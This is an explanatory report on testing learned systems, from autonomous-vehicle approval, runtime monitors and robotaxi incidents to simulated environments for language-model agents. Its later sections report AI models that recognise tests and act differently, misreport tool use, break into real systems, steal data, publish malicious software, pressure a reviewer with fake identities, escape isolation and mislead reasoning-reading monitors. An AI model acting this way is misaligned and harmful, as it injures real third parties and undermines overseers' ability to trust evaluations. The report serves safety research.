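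Regulators are still working on gaps in Regulation 185. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Engineers use traceability records to find this fault in software. An official guidance document went to the World Forum's November session, with adoption planned for March 2027, and a further working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

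One item on that group's list, end-to-end AI, could undermine the shuttle's safety case. Some newer vehicles use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from camera images to driving decisions. Japan warned in October 2026 that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. If the shuttle used one, it would have no detector to score separately and no measured distance to use in a proof. Four of the six sub-claims would disappear, and nearly the whole argument would rest on closed-loop tests of the complete vehicle.

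### The EU rules and the public road

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer must submit documents, including its simulation results, and the vehicle must also meet the regulation's performance requirements and pass its tests, so approval can't rest on simulation alone. The amendment of March 2026 keeps this principle and adds tests for cars that park themselves.

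In one of the new tests, the car must stop before reaching an object placed at various points in its path, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies the object's size. The test is therefore partly circular, because a system that overlooks toddlers could pass with a taller object. Two other provisions reduce this problem by requiring the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its direction of travel and by allowing the authority to demand extra tests. The authority also sets the pass marks, so the manufacturer decides less than it does with a safety case.

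Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU regime approves automated vehicles without first resolving the uncertainty about them. It restricts where they drive, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and relies on road tests and surveillance after the vehicles go on sale. In Eriksson's view, this erases the boundary between testing and use and makes the public the subjects of a repeatedly extended experiment.

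This criticism is largely right as a description, but no system of approval could completely avoid what it describes. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic shows that a developer can't demonstrate a low death rate before release, so some of the evidence has to come from vehicles in use. The more troubling part of the criticism is that pedestrians on the campus, unlike passengers who choose to board the shuttle, haven't consented to take part in its validation.

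Regulators can limit how many people they expose to the risk. The EU's small-series scheme lets fully automated vehicles go without some of the usual approvals, but caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. In 2026 the European Commission lifted the cap only for automated parking, where the maximum speed is 30 km/h. The cap also slows the collection of evidence. If a manufacturer registered 1,500 vehicles every year and each drove 10,000 miles a year, the fleet would reach Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles only in its sixth year, probably after many software changes.

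### Aviation

Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. Their established software guidance relies on traceability and on tests of every condition in the code, neither of which works for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called learning assurance, in which engineers show that the data represent the ODD, keep separate data for verification, and check the network again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. The stages resemble those of AMLAS.

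Aviation rules differ from the road rules mainly in how much authority the learned component may have. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also excludes systems that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps changing. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard for learned components in aircraft.

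There are good reasons for the difference. The shuttle can stop when its sensors disagree, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Airliners also start from a much better safety record, so a learned component has less room to improve safety and more room to reduce it. But aviation's caution has also left it with little operational evidence about learned components in control, whereas driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Small networks like those in ACAS Xu are probably the easiest for aviation regulators to approve, while a camera-based landing system would be as hard to specify as the shuttle's pedestrian detector.

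## Checks after release

A safety case describes one version of the shuttle on the campus as it was during testing. Both can change after release, for example when the university opens a building site, students start riding a new kind of scooter, or the team retrains the detector. Public use also provides the first large sample of real encounters. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, a situation that arises once in ten million miles would occur about every five weeks.

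Some of these situations expose faults. Waymo reported that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). After the problems at construction sites, the company began updating its software on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway driving nine days later (NHTSA, 2026).

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a system in operation and can trigger a safe response. Unlike a recall, which repairs a fault only after it has appeared in cars, a monitor has to act as the problem occurs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such monitors because no test or proof before release can guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its designers foresaw.

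### Three monitors for a runway camera

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to find the runway in simulated pictures from a landing aircraft. They added three monitors, which work in this order:

1. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle, which other sensors would supply, against the approach for which the network is meant. For example, the aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (150 m to 5.6 km) from the runway and bank no more than 10°.
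2. The unfamiliar-input monitor, usually called an out-of-distribution monitor, measures the picture's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges. It rejects the picture if any of these lies at the extremes of the training data, for instance in the outermost 1 per cent.
3. The network looks for the runway, and the model-error monitor examines the numbers in its last layer. During training, the researchers grouped the numbers that had accompanied correct detections and recorded the range of each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose numbers lie outside every group's range.

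The ODD also required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the data contained no weather readings, so the first monitor couldn't check those conditions.

The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test pictures. These are the results with and without monitors, recalculated as shares of the wrong, correct and accepted pictures:

| Monitor | Wrong pictures rejected | Correct pictures rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
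|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct pictures that the error rate among the pictures they accepted hardly fell. The unfamiliar-input monitor did barely better than one that rejected a fifth of the pictures at random, which would catch a fifth of the errors.

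The monitor had much more effect when the researchers degraded the pictures. With medium defocus blur, the network's error rate rose to 42 per cent and the monitor rejected every picture. In the thickest fog, the network was still right on 71 per cent of the pictures, but the monitor rejected 94 per cent of those. A medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, yet the monitor caught only 16 per cent of the errors, presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measures. A rain cape would also barely change those properties.

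Dario and colleagues used a deliberately simple monitor for unfamiliar inputs and a strict definition of an error, so better results are surely possible. They conclude that the monitors raise too many false alarms to be ready for safety-critical use.

A full set of monitors would have to check more than images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds the flow of data and the model's response time. On the shuttle, a check on response time could detect that the computer had fallen 0.2 s behind.

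### From false alarms to stops

The shuttle's camera takes 36,000 pictures an hour, so even a rare false alarm soon recurs:

| False alarms per frame | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 288,000 | 8 hours |

The runway system's model-error monitor, which had the fewest false alarms, wrongly rejected 6.6 per cent of all pictures. At that rate, the shuttle would have a false alarm every second and a half.

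The team could make the shuttle stop only after three alarms in a row, which would delay each stop by two frames, or 2 m of travel at full speed. If false alarms occur in 1 per cent of frames and are independent, they would stop the shuttle about once in 28 hours. But false alarms cluster for the same reasons as missed detections. If each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, the same 1 per cent of frames would cause 45 stops an hour.

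Another approach is to accumulate evidence over many frames. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this to the software that predicts where other road users will go. The monitor compares each prediction with what the road user then did, and looks for a lasting change in the errors. A standard way to do this is to keep a running score,

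*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + ln(*g*(ε<sub>*t*</sub>) / *f*(ε<sub>*t*</sub>))),

where ε<sub>*t*</sub> is the latest error, *f* is its probability in familiar traffic and *g* its probability in unfamiliar traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose large errors occur in 10 per cent of frames in familiar traffic and 50 per cent in unfamiliar traffic, independently from frame to frame. Each large error then adds 1.6 to the score, and each small one subtracts 0.6. With a threshold of 10.5, false alarms are at least an hour apart on average, and the monitor detects unfamiliar traffic after about 2.1 seconds. Raising the threshold to 13.7 increases the average time between false alarms to at least a day and the detection delay to about 2.7 seconds. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026)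 describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

That is a good trade-off for detecting fog or a district where people drive differently, but it does not help protect a pedestrian 20 m ahead, because the shuttle covers that distance in two seconds.

### The Simplex arrangement

The shuttle also needs something safe to do when an alarm sounds. In the Simplex arrangement, a high-performance (possibly learned) controller drives most of the time, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when danger approaches. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex so they could try complex new controllers safely.

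The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a learned planner drives the shuttle and the simple controller only brakes. At 10 m/s, the shuttle needs 15 m to stop. Adding 1 m for travel between checks and 1 m for measurement error gives 17 m, so the monitor must switch when it measures an obstacle in the shuttle's path at that distance or less. At 5 m/s, the same calculation gives 6.5 m, so the planner can stay in control closer to obstacles by slowing down.

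If the engineers can guarantee a deceleration of only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the threshold at full speed rises to 19.5 m. The shuttle then brakes for obstacles that the planner could have dealt with smoothly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce such unnecessary interventions for mobile robots. Their system has several verified controllers and calculates the states from which each can recover in the current context. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

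The monitor also needs a rule for when to switch back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable first. Braking lowers the shuttle's speed, which also lowers the threshold, so a monitor that returned control too early could make the shuttle alternate between braking and accelerating.

None of this helps a pedestrian the detector misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the arrangement to perception and argues for combining different algorithms or sensors, because they are less likely to fail together than copies of the same one. The radar the team added to the shuttle serves this purpose.

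### Checking the monitor itself

A monitor is also software, so it needs its own verification and validation. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) automated the verification in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*.

They worked on Copilot, a language in which NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes a short rule about incoming readings, and Copilot translates it into the programming language C. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18°C. A second program, CopilotVerifier, then proves that the C code matches the rule, in three steps:

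1. At the start, the readings stored by the C code equal those in the rule.
2. If they are equal at any moment, they are still equal after the next reading, whatever it is.
3. At each step, both trigger the same actions with the same values.

Together these cover a run of any length. For the thermostat, the program automatically proved the required 5 small statements about the start and 44 about the steps that follow.

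The work exposed several faults in Copilot, which have since been repaired. One fault made the C code return 1 for the sign of zero, while the rule gave 0. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The proof assumes that the C compiler works correctly, and CopilotVerifier checks the code without the compiler's usual optimisations. By default, it confirms that the rule and the code perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, but does not check the results. It also does not check what the alarm triggers, so a proof about the shuttle's monitor would not cover the brakes.

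A monitor can be verified and still be wrong for its task. Suppose the shuttle's team follows the thermostat example and triggers the brakes when the average of the last five distances falls to 17 m. At 10 m/s, that average is 2 m longer than the current distance, so the brakes come on 2 m too late. CopilotVerifier could still prove the code correct. Such a proof also can't show how many errors a learned monitor catches. Measuring that takes tests like those on the runway pictures.

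### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a unit of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out what went wrong. The taxi had accurately detected and tracked the woman before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

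The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging her about 20 feet (6 m), according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists the three errors that kept the taxi from making an emergency stop: it failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

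The taxi clearly did not monitor its own situation well enough, and its specification also looks weak. The taxi had been tracking a person until moments before the impact and then lost her, which was a good reason to stay still. A rule against moving until someone had located her would probably have prevented the dragging, even with all three errors.

It is less clear whether simulation was at fault, because the three errors do not show whether Cruise had ever simulated a person under a car or which tests the software had passed before release. Koopman (2024), an analysis of the crash, notes that the public version of Exponent's report is redacted. In any case, a simulated test that ends at the first impact could not have revealed this fault.

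Regulators can learn from incidents only if companies describe them fully. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report.

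Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

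Waymo's fleet monitoring identified an event involving a school bus on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The fix reached the last of 3,067 cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the event. Nobody was hit, but Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles. A road test of a million randomly chosen miles would have had a 43 per cent chance of producing no citations, so simulating stops for school buses would have been a much quicker way to look for the fault.

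Waymo's recall report doesn't describe how the August release was tested. Its engineers may have had no suitable school-bus scenario, or they may have had one in which the simulated car stayed stopped when the real car would not have. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for every relevant test and simulation. The specification was flawed because two sensible rules conflicted and the wrong one could take precedence. The fix gives priority to staying stopped.

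The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) told Waymo in a letter that it had counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have had the fix.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, an error by a human remote assistant, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to the assistant, who was in Michigan, about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

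In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the review covers 2,895 cars. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA still has to establish what caused the later incidents.

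### Turning incidents into tests

Developers can turn a recorded incident into a regression test, which they repeat on every new release to check that an old fault has not come back. For a school-bus incident, they would use the car's recordings to rebuild the street, the bus and the traffic in simulation. They would first run the old software, which should drive past the simulated bus as it did past the real one. If it doesn't, the simulation has left out something that mattered, and a successful test of the new software is little evidence that the fault is fixed. They would then replace the recorded drivers with models that react, and vary the lane, the distance and the moment when the stop arm extends, much as Volvo varied the Tempe crash.

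Passing such tests can greatly overstate safety. Suppose the software has 100 separate faults, each of which causes an incident once in ten million miles, so the fleet has one incident per 100,000 miles. After five million miles it has had about 50 incidents, caused by about 39 of the faults. The developers turn all 50 into tests and repair those 39 faults. The pass rate rises from 0 to 100 per cent, but 61 faults remain, and the fleet still has an incident every 164,000 miles. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to the 50 passes, because the developers worked on the software until it passed those tests.

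Choosing between versions has a similar effect even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 100 tests, and each version would fail in 5 per cent of such situations on the road. If their results are independent, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one version fails no more than one test. The team would then release a version with an apparent failure rate of 1 per cent or less.

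A separate test team can reduce the problem by withholding some variations of each incident from the developers. It should still share the incidents themselves so that the developers can repair the faults behind them. The withheld variations test whether a repair works beyond the recorded case, but they can't reveal the other 61 faults. Only new searches or further driving can find those, which is a reason to release an update to a few cars first.

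## Simulated environments for language-model agents

Developers also use simulation to test agents built on language models. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, receives the result as text, and chooses again until it finishes the task. Engineers call each action a tool call, because other software carries it out.

Suppose the university uses an agent to answer passengers' messages about the shuttle and refund their fares. Testers can't let an untried agent pay out real money, so they give it mock tools. A mock payment tool accepts the same calls as the real one and returns the same kind of reply, but it changes only the test's own records. Most parts of a driving test have a counterpart:

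| Part of the test | Shuttle | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | Streets, weather and vehicles | Mock booking system, payment service, files and websites |
| Other actors | Pedestrians and cyclists | A passenger, often played by a second language model |
| Scenario | A pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead | A passenger asks for a refund on someone else's trip |
| Test oracle | The distance stays above zero | Every refund follows a check of the same booking |

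Text is much easier to reproduce than a camera image, so most of the reality gap lies in how the tools and people respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained one agent with a live search engine and another with a simulated one. Both initially opened about 2.5 full web pages per task. By the end of training, the first agent opened 1.5, because real search results often contained the answer, while the second opened 4.0, because the simulator was designed to leave details out of its results. These omissions were useful for training, and the second agent scored slightly better. But a test environment that accidentally differed from the real one in this way would misrepresent how an agent uses its tools.

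### Rules and model judges

A few lines of code can search the event record for a refund that the agent issued without first checking the booking. Testers often use a second language model with written instructions to judge whether the agent's message misled the passenger, because a simple rule can't decide that.

A model judge's mistakes matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the refund agent misleads 1 passenger in 1,000, and the judge catches 95 per cent of these cases but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations. In 100,000 conversations it flags 95 real cases and 999 false ones, so the apparent rate of misbehaviour is about 11 times the true one. The testers can subtract the expected false alarms, but if they assume a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent when it is really 1.1 per cent, their corrected estimate is still about twice the true rate of misbehaviour.

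Comparisons of a model judge's verdicts are more reliable than absolute rates, because the same judge's errors affect both sides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied heavily on model judges in its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company is most confident in results that compare the judges' verdicts under different conditions, and advises more caution about absolute rates.

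### A simulated evacuation planner

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that plans military medical evacuations. The agent sorts requests, chooses landing zones, asks for clearance to fly and shares casualties' records with hospitals.

Its simulated world is a network whose points are places and computers. Links between places have lengths in kilometres. A link between two computers has length 1 if it crosses into a group with different rights to the data, and 0 otherwise. Calculating the shortest permitted path can then show both whether a landing zone is too close to a threat and whether a record could reach a computer that must not hold it.

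Three runtime monitors read the event record. The spatial monitor checks where aircraft and records are or could go. The temporal monitor checks order and timing, such as whether an urgent casualty leaves within an hour. The semantic monitor checks the meaning of free text. Some violations involve all three. For example, an aircraft with protective medical markings may carry only medical cargo. Suppose the agent requests the markings, plans a route across the front line and then adds ammunition to the cargo description. The rules allow each call on its own, but they don't allow the marked aircraft to carry ammunition across the line.

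Before a tool call takes effect, a program called a shield applies it to a copy of the simulated world and runs the monitors there. If they find a violation, the shield blocks the call. A monitor that relies on a guess reports only a presumed violation, and the shield blocks those calls only under a stricter setting.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine scenarios that lead to a violation and nine legitimate ones:

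| Protection | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Any two monitors | 33 to 56% | 0% |
| All three | 11% | 0% |
| All three, stricter setting | 0% | 0% |
| A check of each call with no memory of earlier ones | 67% | 33% |

No successes in nine scenarios is weak evidence, since the true success rate could still be as high as 30 per cent. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variants from seven families of scenarios, varying distances, timings, approvals and texts. The three monitors missed no violation and refused no legitimate variant, which puts the upper limit on each error rate at about 2 per cent. The variants also exposed a fault in the shield that the handwritten scenarios had not revealed. The shield had refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind because two parts of the program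 looked up the same approval differently. A second set of scenarios, about supply convoys, gave identical results but adds little evidence about the error rates, because the researchers had built it as a copy of the first.

In closed-loop tests, the planner could try something else after a refusal. With a small language model as the planner and a malicious instruction in its input, 6 of 12 runs reached a forbidden state without the shield and none of 12 did with it. The researchers then ran 400 episodes using a simple program without access to the rules as the planner. With the shield, violations fell from 77 per cent to zero, but the share of episodes in which the planner delivered the casualty's record also fell, from 100 to 85 per cent. All 60 failed deliveries occurred where no permitted hospital was reachable, so the shield's refusals were correct.

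The researchers wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so these results cover only violations they thought of. Late in the work, they found that three tools could place a record without passing the spatial check, and that the agent could give itself an approval that was supposed to come from someone else. Neither fault was in the rules. The researchers repaired both faults and repeated the experiments. An automated test now calls every tool that can place a record and checks that the shield refuses a forbidden placement.

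### Predictions compared with real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared how OpenAI's models behaved in simulation and in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. A model judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After each release, the same judge examined the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

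Predicted rates were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. For the types of misbehaviour where the simulation could be compared with tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, the simulation was right in 92 per cent of cases and the tests in 54 per cent.

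Across releases and types of misbehaviour, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the method's accuracy, because some types are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the one release with predictions fixed in advance, assuming that rates would not change did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8.

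The largest error was in predicting how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

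These are open-loop tests, because the user never responds to the new reply. Coding agents are harder to test this way, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. As with recorded traffic, the recorded results stop fitting once the new model acts differently from the original. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model produce the tool results. That model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only network services.

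In the test of realism, a model judge saw one real and one simulated run and was asked which was real. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed.

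### Tests that models recognise

A language model can infer from the wording of a task that it is being tested, and may then behave differently, whereas a shuttle's detector processes a foam dummy like any other object. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from conventional tests and 5.38 per cent of those from real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, explained much of the difference. For simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

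A model may recognise a test without acting on it. In tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. According to Upstox, an Indian broker's news site, Anthropic found that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, which generally became more compliant.

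Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of cases when it treats a situation as real and in 0.1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real conversations, testers will measure a rate of 0.11 per cent, but the rate in real conversations will be 0.96 per cent.

A model that recognises a simulation may also behave worse in it than it would in reality. Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The rates could therefore overstate how often these models would harm real people, but only if the models can tell when people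 are real.

### Simulations connected to the internet

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had not been able to tell. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that there was no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The September report describes four incidents, which took place over seven runs:

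| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's system | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed | Simulated |
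| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew its claim that the models had believed the targets were simulated, because that claim rested on what the models had written. Researchers had since shown each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly.

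The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately opened the internet connection to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when researchers replayed the worst-case run from one point, Mythos 5 restarted the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake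 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

### Building safer test environments

Isolation is the first requirement, and testers have to verify it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to check the configuration before every evaluation. A correct configuration may not be enough. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, so Anthropic also wants testers to look for weaknesses in the isolation beforehand, under close human supervision.

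The task must also be solvable within its limits, and the agent needs a way to give up. The research model went looking elsewhere after its target shut down. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to stop, the model stopped every time within four turns of losing its target. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks don't explain all such behavior.

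Testers should state limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment. If an agent is told "You do not have internet access" and this is false, it has a reason to treat real systems as fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model interacted with the company's systems (67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent without the evidence). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. However, instructions can become less effective during a long run. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

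Monitors have to watch tests as they run. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, so someone who read a random 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six. Monitors that read the model's reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. One Anthropic monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the reasoning, which called the targets simulated, and about 50 per cent when it was given only the actions and their results. But for the research model, the reasoning revealed the harm, so testers need both monitors that read the reasoning and monitors that don't.

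Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic, but AISI now requires a justification for each connection instead of allowing one by default. Even ordinary office tasks can go wrong with a live connection. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that when a mock government form failed to open, an unreleased Claude model went to the real website and submitted the form there. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards work.

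Finally, testers should count a harmful action as a failure even if the model's reasoning called the target fake. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to reach that conclusion because so many of their training environments are simulations. In replays, Mythos 5 did not reliably abandon its original plan to publish the software unless a line of text explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet, and few real systems carry such a label.
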